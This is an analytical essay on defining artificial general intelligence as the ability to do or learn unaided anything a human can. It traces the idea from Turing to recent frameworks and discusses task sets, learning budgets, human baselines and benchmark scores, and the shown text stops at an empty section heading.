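# Defining artificial general intelligence as the ability to do, or learn unaided, anything a human can

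## The definition and its history

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with about as wide a range of abilities as a human's. Several large companies are trying to build it, and they describe it in different ways. In Science Friday's *‘Artificial General Intelligence’ Is Apparently Coming. What Is It?* (2025), the broadcaster Ira Flatow introduced the subject with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which has named AGI as its founding goal, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who describes AGI as a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". Researchers have not agreed on a definition, so two people can watch the same system do the same things and still disagree about whether it is an AGI.

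Under one common definition, a system is an AGI if it can do anything a human can do (the doing clause) or if it can teach itself anything a human could learn (the learning clause). We call this the do-or-learn definition. Its wording has no known author.

A competent adult who knows no Finnish can't read a Finnish newspaper, but nobody concludes that she lacks general intelligence, because she could learn to read it with a textbook, some recordings and a few years of effort. The learning clause covers cases like hers. Without it, neither she nor anyone else would meet the definition, since no single person can do everything that other people can.

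A machine that doesn't know Finnish can still meet the definition if it could learn Finnish unaided, as a person could. So a system needs no particular knowledge to qualify, and it might start out knowing rather little. Extensive knowledge isn't enough, either. A system fluent in two hundred languages but unable to learn another would fall short, because people learn new languages all the time.

### Some basic terms

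AGI is usually contrasted with narrow AI, meaning a system that performs one task or a few related ones. The standard example is IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov but could only play chess. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012), in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, added Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. They pointed out that engineers would have to reprogram much of Watson's technology, and people would have to score the relevant data by hand, before it could be used in insurance or call-centre work. They compared this to performing brain surgery on a person each time she meets a new kind of task.

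The learning clause requires a system to acquire new skills unaided. Narrow systems do acquire new skills, in a sense, but engineers do most of the work. The first requirement for an AGI on Adams and colleagues' list is that it can take on new tasks without anyone reprogramming it. The system may change its structure over time, even dramatically, as long as it makes the changes itself.

Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute who studies cognition in AI systems, told Science Friday in January 2025 that ChatGPT was more general than Deep Blue but could not do the range of things that humans do. She also drew attention to the word "cognitive" in descriptions like Hassabis's, which excludes physical work such as fixing the plumbing or reroofing a house. The do-or-learn definition has no such qualifier, so as worded it includes physical work.

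An operational definition is one that specifies which observations or tests would settle whether a term applies. The do-or-learn definition, as it stands, isn't operational: it includes no test and no time limit. In 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, collected four attempts at something more definite. MIRI's *What is AGI?* has them in rough order of difficulty:

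- a version of the Turing test, in which a program has to convince half the judges, over a 30-minute conversation, that it is human;
- the coffee test, in which a robot enters an unfamiliar American house and works out how to make coffee;
- the robot college student test, in which a robot enrols at a university, takes the same classes as everyone else and earns a degree;
- the employment test, in which machines have to be capable of doing economically important jobs.

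Of these, the student test comes closest to the learning clause, because a degree course consists of things the student doesn't know on arrival.

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. Benchmarks are useful, but a system can do well on one without having the ability it is meant to measure. Chess is an example. MIRI recalled that in 1958 Allen Newell and his co-authors thought a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour, and that as late as 1976 the statistician I. J. Good took grandmaster-level chess as a sign that machine ultra-intelligence was very near. A machine later played chess at grandmaster level without having general intelligence.

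A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, consists mostly of a very large collection of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, which normally stay fixed while people use the model. The context window is the text and other input that the model can take into account at one time, such as the user's instructions, the conversation so far and any documents supplied. The harness is the software around the model that gives it input, carries out the actions it chooses (such as running a search or editing a file) and manages its memory.

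A machine's knowledge of Finnish might be in any of three places. It could be in the weights, because the training data contained a lot of Finnish. It could be in the context window, if someone put a Finnish grammar there, and the model could use it for as long as it stayed there. Or it could be in notes from earlier lessons, which the harness stored and brought back when the model needed them. Anyone applying the do-or-learn definition has to decide whether all of these count as the system's own ability, and so whether the "system" is the model alone or the model with its harness.

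In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) argued that tests should cover the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose the inner workings and the parts may not be cleanly separable. They conceded that the intelligence testers credit to a model then depends on the harness, which is a bit like judging a person more intelligent because she was given a calculator.

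### From the child machine to the employment test

The idea that a machine might reach human ability by learning is almost half a century older than the term AGI. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) considered how to build a machine that could pass for a human in typed conversation. He guessed that it would need no more than about a billion binary digits of storage. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day, so he calculated that sixty programmers would need fifty years to write it, if none of their work had to be discarded.

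Turing wanted a quicker method, so he looked at how an adult mind develops from its initial state, its education and its other experience. He proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, because a small mechanism would be easy to program. The education might then take about as much work as a human child's. He didn't expect the first child machine to be good, so the experimenter would teach it, see how well it learned, alter the design and try again. This process would resemble evolution, but with more foresight.

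Turing described a machine in which a punishment signal makes the preceding behaviour less likely to recur and a reward signal makes it more likely. He reported teaching such a machine a few things, though he admitted his methods were unorthodox. He also saw that rewards and punishments alone convey very little information, so the teacher would need a language as well. He didn't think the machine's lack of legs or eyes mattered much, because he thought Helen Keller's education showed that teaching can succeed wherever teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions.

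A newly built child machine of the kind Turing proposed would completely fail the definition's first clause, on doing what a human can, so it could qualify only through what it could learn. But Turing's machine has a teacher throughout, whereas the second clause requires a system to learn unaided. Much of the later history differs from the definition in the same way.

The term first appeared in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, where Gubrud (1997) expressed concern that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI would set off an unstable arms race. By advanced artificial general intelligence he meant AI systems at least as complex and as fast as the human brain. They would be able to "acquire, manipulate and reason with general knowledge", and people could use them at almost any stage of industrial or military work that would otherwise require human intelligence. The systems need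 not be conscious or resemble a brain. Gubrud was interested in whether they could replace human brains in work such as running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle.

Gubrud's definition includes the verb "acquire", so learning was part of the idea of AGI from the first use of the term. The definition was limited to industrial or military work, but Burnell and colleagues quoted it without the words "industrial or military", which makes it sound as if it covered everything humans do. Gubrud, writing for a nanotechnology conference, also noted that once such a machine exists, its owners can copy it. The copies would already know what the first machine had learned, without the 20 years of education that a person needs.

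Gubrud's paper didn't popularize the term, and according to Burnell and colleagues, the AI researcher Shane Legg coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's work. Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, is a co-author of Burnell's paper, so this account is partly his own. He coined the term for a book that Ben Goertzel was preparing, which Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin published in 2007 as *Artificial General Intelligence*. The book defines an AGI as an AI system with a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control that can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, and can learn to solve new problems that it knew nothing about when it was built.

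Goertzel and Pennachin's definition contains both halves of the do-or-learn definition but differs from it in two ways. It joins them with "and", so a system has to be able to solve problems already and also learn to solve new ones. It also doesn't mention humans, and its standard, "a variety of complex problems", is considerably easier to meet than "anything a human can do".

Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI research, supplied the human comparison in a 2005 article that Adams and colleagues quoted at length. He wrote about "human-level" AI, not AGI, and argued that real human-level AI would imply that machines could do most of the tasks that people do for pay. One way to achieve this would be to build a special-purpose machine for each job, but Nilsson preferred general-purpose, "educable" systems, which could learn, and which people could teach, to do any of the thousands of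 jobs that humans do. He would start with something like Turing's child machine, but with more built in. Its initial abilities would be "minimal, although extensive", and would include the ability to improve by learning.

Nilsson's employment test came from the same article. AI programs pass if they can do the jobs humans ordinarily do, and researchers can track progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably, as Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* reported. Because many of today's jobs will disappear, as the manufacture of buggy whips did, Nilsson later decided that machines need only be *capable* of automating the jobs, whether or not any employer uses them that way. The test then depends less on wages and firms' preferences and more on what the machines can do.

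MIRI favoured the employment test and suggested running it by listing economically important jobs and setting a vocational exam for each, such as the test for a commercial driver's licence. MIRI acknowledged that no single human could pass every exam on a long list, which makes the test look unfair, and proposed considering what people could do with training. Many unusually skilled people might pass nearly all the exams if they had a lifetime to train for each one, and an AGI could presumably train itself much faster. The test of doing jobs therefore came to depend on the ability to learn them, as in the Finnish example.

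The shorter definitions that most people see have moved between the two ideas. In July 2022, Wikipedia's *Artificial general intelligence* defined AGI as the ability to "understand or learn any intellectual task that a human being can". This is close to the do-or-learn definition but covers only intellectual tasks. The article's opening sentence now describes a type of AI that matches or surpasses human capabilities across most or all cognitive tasks. Learning now appears in the second sentence, which mentions transferring skills between domains and solving new problems without reprogramming.

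### Doing and learning on one map

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, February 2026) sorts definitions of AGI along two axes. The first separates AI that can already do tasks from AI that can learn to do them. The second is the scope of the tasks: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do.

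Goldfeder and colleagues plotted popular definitions as points on a plane. A coarser grid that places each definition by its wording is enough here, but it needs three more entries. Legg and Marcus Hutter's "universal intelligence" (2007) is the ability to achieve goals across all computable environments. Under OpenAI's charter, an AGI is a highly autonomous system that does better than humans at most of the work that has economic value. Goldfeder and colleagues propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, which describes a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks beyond human reach.

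| Scope of tasks | Can do them | Can learn to do them |
|---|---|---|
| Anything | Universal intelligence | |
| Anything important | | Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence |
| Anything humans can do | Hassabis's description (cognitive tasks only); **the doing clause** | Wikipedia in 2022 (intellectual tasks only); **the learning clause** |
| Anything humans can do that is important | OpenAI's charter; Nilsson's employment test | Nilsson's educable systems |

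The do-or-learn definition takes up the whole third row, but the fit isn't perfect because its two clauses differ slightly in scope. The doing clause covers what humans can do, while the learning clause covers anything a human could learn, including skills nobody has yet, such as playing an instrument that hasn't been invented.

Goldfeder and colleagues clearly preferred definitions based on learning. They argued that checking whether a system can do everything would mean adding benchmarks forever, whereas a definition based on learning provides a metric, the speed at which a system adapts to new tasks. They would still reject the do-or-learn definition, because they deny that human intelligence is general and think it inconsistent to call a human range of skills "general".

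The argument from measurement has merit but is slightly overstated. Testers who measure how fast a system learns still have to choose which new tasks to set, and the possible new tasks are as endless as the old ones. Learning speed is also a matter of degree. Testers can use it to rank systems, but whether a system is an AGI is a yes-or-no question, so someone has to decide how fast a system must learn to qualify.

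## What "can do or could learn" requires

The do-or-learn definition is easier to examine as a condition on tasks. Let T be a set of tasks, and let B be the learning budget, meaning the time, practice, data, money and outside help a system may use to acquire a skill. A system is then an AGI if it meets this condition:

> For every task in T, the system either performs the task to the required standard now or learns to do so within B.

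This version applies the "or" to each task separately. The everyday wording could also mean that a system must either be able to do everything or be able to learn everything. The two readings can give different results for a system that already does half the tasks and could learn the other half. It can't do everything, and it might not be able to learn everything either, because doing a task doesn't prove that one could have learned it. Deep Blue played chess because engineers built it to, and it couldn't have taught itself the game. The task-by-task reading is more sensible because it accepts a system that can end up with every human skill, and it would be odd to reject one just because engineers built some of those skills in.

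### Why the learning clause matters most

Adults had to learn most of what they can do. A newborn can cry, suck and grip a finger, but skills such as reading and bookkeeping come later. A list of what a person can do today is therefore mostly a list of what she has learned so far.

The learning clause alone determines which systems qualify, apart from a few things that people do without learning them, such as reflexes. If "anything a human can do" includes learning, such as learning a language, then a system that fully satisfies the doing clause can also learn whatever humans can learn, which satisfies the learning clause. The reverse isn't true, since a system might be able to learn everything without having learned any of it yet.

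MIRI imagined a "Kludge AI" that engineers make by joining many of the best narrow programs into one system. It would be terrible at most tasks, mediocre at some and superhuman at a few. MIRI pointed out that individual people are rather similar, since most of us are poor or mediocre at most things and well above average at only a few. But the Kludge AI can't solve fairly arbitrary new problems or apply what it has learned in one field to another. A test of learning would therefore distinguish it from a person, which a list of current abilities wouldn't do very well.

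Because of the "or", a system isn't penalized for skills it hasn't learned yet, as in the Finnish example. This makes testing harder, because a system that fails an exam might still be able to learn the material. The examiner has to let it study and then test it again.

### Which tasks belong in T

"Anything a human can do" might mean whatever one particular person could do or learn, or it might mean every task that at least one person could do or learn. The second set would combine the abilities of translators, cellists and heart surgeons. It is much larger than the first, and nobody alive has mastered all of it.

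MIRI's argument about vocational exams allowed people a lifetime of training for each exam, so someone facing 200 exams would need 200 lifetimes. The argument therefore supports the claim that a talented person could learn any one of the jobs, but not that she could learn all of them.

People use "could learn anything" loosely. We might say a bright eighteen-year-old could become anything she likes, meaning that she could become a surgeon, a concert pianist or a patent lawyer, even though she only has time for one or two of these. If an AGI has to be able to learn each task separately, starting fresh each time, it has to match roughly that eighteen-year-old. If it has to learn all of them within a single human lifetime, it has to learn more than any person ever has.

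Software might be able to combine all human abilities. Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, noted that people can't easily transfer their capabilities to one another, whereas AI programs at least theoretically can. He thought that a single agent with all the abilities of the narrow programs of 2020 would outperform any individual on average across all possible problem domains, though perhaps not humanity "seen as a single agent". Humanity's abilities include more than pooled individual skills, because it builds airliners and runs postal systems, which no single human does. The phrase "anything a human can do" doesn't naturally cover these.

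Yampolskiy also described an imaginary company that announces a human-level AI. A customer finds that it can't multiply 317 by 913 or memorize a phone number, and the company replies that most people can't either. That reply is reasonable if T contains only what most people can do on the spot. Under the learning clause, it works only if the system could learn to do these things, because schoolchildren learn long multiplication and, as Yampolskiy mentioned, people have memorized 100,000 digits of pi.

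Taken literally, "anything" covers more than almost anyone would require of a machine. Yampolskiy's paper opens with the novelist Robert Heinlein's list of what a human being should be able to do, which includes changing a diaper, butchering a hog, writing a sonnet, comforting the dying and dying gallantly. Changing a diaper requires hands. Comforting the dying may work only if the dying person believes that another human is present, and it's not clear what dying gallantly would mean for a machine. Whoever applies the definition therefore has to leave some tasks out of T and give a reason for each omission. Possible reasons are that a task depends on having a body, on legal status (as voting does) or on being a particular person, such as somebody's sister.

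In *Concepts is All You Need*, Voss and Jovanović (2023) define AGI by cognitive tasks and argue that a highly effective AGI could make do with a view of a computer screen, some text or sound, and control of a mouse and keyboard. They call this the "Helen Hawking" model, after Helen Keller and Stephen Hawking, who both made outstanding intellectual contributions despite severe limits on their senses or movement. The model plausibly describes a very useful system, but it leaves out the physical work that the do-or-learn definition includes.

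There is no natural way to count tasks. Chess might be one task, or openings and endgames might be two, or every type of endgame might be a separate task. How tasks are divided doesn't affect a condition that applies to all of them, but it can greatly change any percentage score.

### The learning budget

"Could learn" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how much time or other resources the system may use to learn. With unlimited time, a program that tried every possible sequence of actions would eventually solve any task that has a finite solution it could recognize as correct, but few people would call that general intelligence. If the system is allowed no resources for learning, the definition covers only what it can already do.

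The budget limits what the system may use. It also limits what a human could learn, and therefore which tasks belong in T. Yampolskiy suggested treating a task as out of human reach if it would take a person more than 120 years, a very optimistic estimate of a human lifespan.

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and one of Goldfeder's co-authors, said that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice. He was disputing Elon Musk's claim that superintelligence had arrived. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) reported that LeCun compared the teenagers' learning with "level 5" self-driving, in which a car drives in all conditions without human intervention, and said that such self-driving still doesn't exist.

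A 20-hour limit on learning to drive is less clear than it looks, because it leaves out the learner's 17 years before the first lesson. By then she has long practised judging distances and predicting what pedestrians will do, and she has watched other people drive. If that experience doesn't count toward her limit, it's hard to say why a machine's earlier training should count toward its own. LeCun also set the machine a harder task than the teenager's, since a teenager with 20 hours' practice can't drive safely on every road in all weather.

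### A worked example

Suppose that T contains 100 tasks, all of which a person could learn. A system can do 70 of them without practice. It learns another 20 with no more practice than a person would need, and 8 more only with a hundred times that much. It never learns the remaining 2.

| What counts as success | Tasks passed out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Doing the task at once | 70 |
| Doing it at once, or learning it with a human amount of practice | 90 |
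| Doing it at once, or learning it with up to a hundred times that practice | 98 |

Every row describes the same system, so someone who thinks AGI is close can quote 98 and someone who doesn't can quote 70 without either making a factual mistake. But none of the scores meets the definition, because "anything" means all 100. More practice wouldn't help with the last 2, so to call this system an AGI, someone would have to remove them from T or accept less than "anything".

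The 8 slow tasks show why the units of the budget matter. A hundred times LeCun's 20 hours is 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work. For a skill that takes people 10,000 hours, it is a million hours, or about 114 years of nonstop practice. But a thousand copies of a program could complete a million hours in six weeks, if they could pool what they learned. The system would fail such a task if the tester counted hours of practice, but might well pass if the tester counted calendar days.

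A second system might do none of the 100 tasks at first but be able to learn all of them with a human amount of practice. It would meet the definition despite scoring zero on the first day, while the system that scored 70 would not. An employer who needed work done that day would still choose the system that scored 70. Because the definition counts what a system could learn, it can be a poor guide to how useful the system is now.

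### Acquiring knowledge and having it

Voss and Jovanović would probably accept this result. They expect an AGI to perform novel tasks especially, and nobody can give a system the knowledge for unforeseen tasks in advance. They concluded that the ability to acquire knowledge is much more important to the design of an AGI than having knowledge. LeCun similarly thinks that real intelligence appears in solving new problems without prior training, not in accumulated knowledge or learned skills, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*.

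Voss and Jovanović require a system to add to its knowledge bit by bit and correct it later, throughout its life and mostly without a human involved. It has to do this in real time and with limited resources. It should also be able to learn in many of the ways people do, including from a single example, by imitation, by exploring and by reading.

They tested a small part of this in August 2023 with AIGO, a system from Voss's company that started with only a few thousand general concepts, such as "person" and "red". They gave it 419 simple statements, some of which corrected earlier ones (for example, that Tina wants a dog and a cat, and later that she only wants a cat), and then asked 737 questions. AIGO answered 88.89% correctly. Anthropic's Claude 2, which had far more general knowledge, scored 35.33%, and OpenAI's GPT-4 couldn't perform the test and scored under 1%.

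The result illustrates that a system can know very little and still take in new facts well. It is weak evidence for anything more, because the winning system's developers ran the comparison and scored the answers, and the system was compared with models that are now long out of date. Remembering which pets Tina wants also requires far less than learning a trade does.

The philosopher John Haugeland thought that putting learning first was a mistake. In a 1985 passage quoted in *Tumbug* (Atkins, 2024), he argued that AI research had found knowledge itself to be extraordinarily complex, contrary to the usual assumption that knowing is straightforward and acquiring knowledge is the hard part. Even the general structure of a system with common sense was unclear, so it was far from apparent what a learning system would need to acquire, and the project of acquiring it "can't get off the ground".

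This argument assumes that designers must understand the structure of knowledge before they can build something that acquires it. Two years earlier, Scott (1983) had taken nearly the opposite view in *Learning*, arguing that the main practical use of learning in AI would be to acquire knowledge that people can't readily formalize. The evidence from language models has since favored Scott's view, because they learned a good deal of common sense from text without their developers ever writing out its structure.

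A weaker version of Haugeland's point, that a learner needs some knowledge to start from, seems right to me. The teenager can learn to drive in 20 hours because she already knows what roads, brakes and pedestrians are. The do-or-learn definition sets no minimum for prior knowledge, but a system that knew nothing would have little chance of learning to drive within a 20-hour limit.

### When broad training looks like learning

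Language models get most of their knowledge from pretraining, the first stage of training, which uses a very large body of text and other data. If that data is broad enough, a model may appear to learn a new task when it is drawing on examples of the same task from pretraining.

*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (Kriuk, 2026), a self-published monograph, comes close to this objection. Kriuk argues that making models larger produces "broader narrow intelligence", meaning systems that handle more of the tasks they were implicitly trained for. He grants that these systems cover a huge range, from poetry to legal summaries to fixing Python code, but doubts that they can adapt to new tasks without human help. Someone usually has to write a suitable prompt, train the model further on chosen examples or decide which documents it should look up.

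A model satisfies the doing clause for a given task even if it can do the task only because pretraining covered it. But the definition covers anything a human can do, and nobody can test every task, so testers have to generalize from a sample. If a system passed 20 unfamiliar tasks by learning them, that is some reason to expect it to learn the next one. If it passed because all 20 were in its training data, there is much less reason to expect this. The two cases can look identical from outside, so a score of 90 in the invented example could belong to systems with very different chances of handling new tasks. Testers can reduce the uncertainty by using tasks invented after the developers collected the training data, although a new task may still closely resemble an old one.

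Kriuk also wants an adaptive system to change its own structure to suit the problem. He complains that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, doesn't turn into a decision tree (a branching series of simple questions) when one would work better. But human brains don't do that either. People learn to follow a decision tree on paper, and the do-or-learn definition would require only that of a machine.

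### Is human learning general?

The term "artificial general intelligence" suggests that the tasks a human could learn are in some sense general. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence is a useful comparison, because its definition doesn't mention humans at all. Their 2007 measure gives each agent π a score:

**Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)**

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer program could simulate (a "computable" environment) and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. An environment with a 10-bit program gets a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program about one in a million. An agent therefore scores well by succeeding in many environments, with the simple ones counting most.

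Universal intelligence sets no passing score and has no separate requirement to learn. Learning raises an agent's score only by helping it collect more reward. Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, notes that the measure can only be approximated in practice, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly. He adds that the result depends on which abstract computer runs the programs, and that a suitable choice can make any agent score as optimal. Someone must therefore still choose a standard, even though the definition doesn't refer to humans.

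Yampolskiy used a similarly wide scope, calling an agent general only if it can learn anything another agent can. A single task that some other agent can learn and no human can would therefore show that humans aren't general. His candidates were tasks that narrow programs could already do in 2020, such as estimating what a person's face looks like from a recording of her speech, recovering passwords from the sound of typing, and predicting someone's age and smoking status from a picture of the retina. He also quoted the AI researcher François Chollet, who said that people are decent at finding a short route through a set of cities, but when the goal is the *longest* route, they do worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest city next.

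Yampolskiy took another example from LeCun, who imagined cutting the optic nerve and inserting a device that shuffles its fibres at random, always in the same way. Each eye sends signals to the brain through about a million of these fibres. The shuffled signal would contain as much information as before, but LeCun was certain that the visual cortex would never learn to see as well as it normally does, even if the operation took place in infancy. The brain's connections are largely local, so they suit an image in which neighbouring signals belong together. A computer program without local connections wouldn't have this difficulty.

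These examples aren't proof. Nobody has performed LeCun's operation, and people might be able to learn to detect smoking from a retina even though no one has. Yampolskiy saw the problem and proposed estimating how fast an average person can process the material, then checking whether the task would take more than 120 years. Still, he needs only one good example, and chess probably provides it. Goldfeder and colleagues point out that programs far better than Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest player ever, are no longer particularly hard to write, while no human can play at that level.

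I think Yampolskiy is right that humans aren't general in his sense, but this barely weakens the do-or-learn definition. T contains only tasks that a human could learn, so it leaves out seeing through a shuffled optic nerve and playing chess as well as the best programs. Yampolskiy wrote that an AGI restricted to human domains and human capacity is the same as human-level AI, and he reserved "AGI" for something he considered equivalent to superintelligence. He and a supporter of the do-or-learn definition could therefore agree about everything a system can do and disagree only about whether to call it AGI.

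LeCun and Hassabis argued publicly over the same question in 2025. LeCun called the concept of general intelligence "complete BS" on a podcast, and Hassabis replied on X that he was "just plain incorrect", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Musk said "Demis is right", according to Crypto India Magazine's *Demis Hassabis and Yann LeCun Clash*.

Goldfeder and colleagues report that Hassabis and Musk accuse them of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. On this view, the human brain is general in the same way as a Turing machine (an idealized computer that can run any program), so it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that it's far from obvious that brains have this property even approximately. They add that even if brains do, people have finite time, memory and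 attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

"Enough time, memory and data" puts no limit on learning. An ordinary laptop with unlimited memory could also run any program, so the argument doesn't identify anything special about people. If a human could learn anything computable, T would also expand to include everything computable, which is far more than most users of the definition intend. Limiting learning to a human lifetime avoids this, but it means accepting LeCun's point that people can learn only a limited range of things.

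Humans may be able to learn only a minute fraction of all possible tasks but still a large share of the tasks that anyone has a reason to do. Most of the "possible problems" in Goldfeder and colleagues' comparison have no pattern to learn, like a huge table of random numbers. They also cite the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which implies that no single learning method is best for every problem. Chollet, in a passage that Yampolskiy quoted, observed that the theorem gives equal weight to every possible problem, and that the problems of practical relevance in our universe aren't distributed that way.

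LeCun's remaining complaint is about the word: "I object to the use of 'general' to mean 'human level'", he said in a follow-up quoted by Crypto India Magazine. Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate the response that this is mere semantics, and answer that semantics matter a great deal when a field is naming its goal. They argue that researchers who think humans are general may aim only to imitate them, and so neglect valuable tasks that no human can do. That is a reasonable argument for choosing a different name or a different goal, but it doesn't make the do-or-learn condition incoherent, since T and B can be written down without the word "general".

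## Which human and which pass mark

A system meets the do-or-learn condition only if it performs each task "to the required standard", but the definition doesn't specify that standard. Testers therefore have to choose a human baseline, which is the person or group they compare the system with, and a pass mark, which is the level of performance relative to that baseline that counts as success.

How well a system scores can depend heavily on which people it is compared with. Between five and six million people speak Finnish, out of more than eight billion. A system that can read a few simple sentences of Finnish therefore outperforms over 99% of the world's population at reading the language, but it does worse than nearly every adult in Helsinki.

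OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a large group of academics have each tried to settle the matter, with quite different results.

### Most economically valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 charter requires artificial general intelligence to outperform "humans" at "most" economically valuable work, meaning work that people will pay for. "Humans" could mean the typical worker in each job, the best worker or somebody picked at random. The charter also doesn't specify how to count work when deciding what qualifies as "most" of it.

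Suppose an economy has 40 office workers who earn $100,000 each and 60 manual workers who earn $40,000 each. A system outperforms every office worker but can't do any manual work. It covers 40% of the jobs but 62.5% of the wages ($4 million of $6.4 million), so it is an AGI if we count pay but not if we count jobs.

The charter doesn't mention physical work either. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) noted in *Levels of AGI* that OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021, which suggested to them that OpenAI didn't mean its definition to include robots. This is weak evidence, because a company can drop a line of research for many reasons, and much economically valuable work, such as plumbing and roofing, is physical.

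Morris and colleagues also objected that some abilities we associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, have no clear price. And they thought an economic definition implies that somebody has to deploy a system before it counts as AGI. The charter's wording doesn't quite require that, since a system could outperform accountants in a trial without any firm using it. Nilsson had already avoided this problem in his employment test by requiring only that machines be able to do the jobs.

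OpenAI may now be less attached to the term "AGI". It published new principles in 2026, and heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) summed up the change as less about AGI and more about power.

### Percentiles of skilled adults

Morris and colleagues, who all worked at Google DeepMind, proposed rating a system separately on how well it performs and on how wide a range of tasks it can do. Their scale for performance has five levels above "no AI":

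| Level | Performance required |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| Exceptional (called "Virtuoso" before a revision in September 2025) | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| Superhuman | Better than all humans |

"Skilled adults" are adults who have the skill in question, so testers would compare a system's written English only with that of literate people. This deals with the Finnish problem. But a percentile is an awkward standard for a definition about what humans "can do", because half of licensed drivers are worse than the median one and can still drive. A fixed standard such as the driving test fits "can do" better, and MIRI's vocational exams would have been fixed standards too. Percentiles are more useful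 where no exam exists, because testers need only a sample of people and some way of ranking their work.

Morris and colleagues say a general system must handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning new skills, knowing when to ask for help, and understanding what other people think. They consider learning essential because developers can't prepare a system in advance for every possible use.

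Morris's list includes learning as one of the required abilities, so learning can't substitute for the others as it can under the do-or-learn definition. A system that could learn any skill as fast as a person, but had learned none yet, would satisfy that definition and fail almost everything on Morris's list.

Morris and colleagues didn't say what share of tasks a system must pass. They expected it to be very high but probably below 100%, because individual humans have uneven abilities too and we still call them generally intelligent. But they also wrote that testers can show a system isn't an AGI at a given level by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. Taken strictly, that sets the pass mark for ordinary tasks at 100%. The two statements are compatible only if the permitted failures are all on unusual tasks. That may be what they meant, since they expected a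 system's remaining failures to eventually become too specialized to matter in practice.

Morris and colleagues also placed other people's definitions on the scale. They gave a rating of Emerging to the standard used by Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who argued in 2023 that the best language models were already AGIs. Legg's own definition, about the cognitive tasks people can typically do, matched Competent, and OpenAI's matched the level now called Exceptional. So the human that people have in mind when they use the term may be anyone from an unskilled beginner to one of the best 1% of professionals.

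The pass mark matched to OpenAI's charter looks too strict to me. An employer who wants to replace a typical bookkeeper doesn't need one of the best in the country, and a cheap system at the 60th percentile would be enough.

### A score out of 100

Morris and colleagues deliberately chose not to build a test. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, specified one and used it to score two models. By their definition, an AGI has mental skills at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. They mean a single adult, and explicitly exclude the combined knowledge of all educated people. They also leave out physical abilities and the specialized know-how that particular jobs need.

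The framework takes its tasks from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists drew up by giving people many different tests and finding which results tend to rise and fall together. The framework covers ten broad abilities, worth 10 points each, and a score of 100 counts as AGI.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
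| General knowledge | Say what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed dates and flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a short list and reverse it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the name of someone met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
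| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Spot the odd one out in a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out a passage quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

These scores describe AI in 2025. Todd, who hadn't run the tests, guessed in *Do we already have AGI?* that the later GPT-5.4 would score higher with a suitable harness, especially on memory, but strongly doubted that it would get full marks everywhere.

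GPT-5's score of 57 comes from graders, who judge whether the system can do each type of task and award points. The framework allows for disagreement between them. Hendrycks and colleagues didn't test a sample of humans, and the score doesn't mean that GPT-5 outperforms 57% of people or can do 57% of what they do. Burnell and colleagues later made the fair criticism that existing efforts of this kind lacked robust comparisons with human performance.

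It's also unclear how many well-educated adults would score 100. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that someone with full marks would be highly proficient at everything tested, which is more than having a college degree. The tests include calculus, sketching, detecting rhymes in invented words and picking out the wrong note in a tune. Plenty of graduates would presumably lose a few points, so the score compares GPT-5 with an idealized adult.

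### Ten faculties and no total

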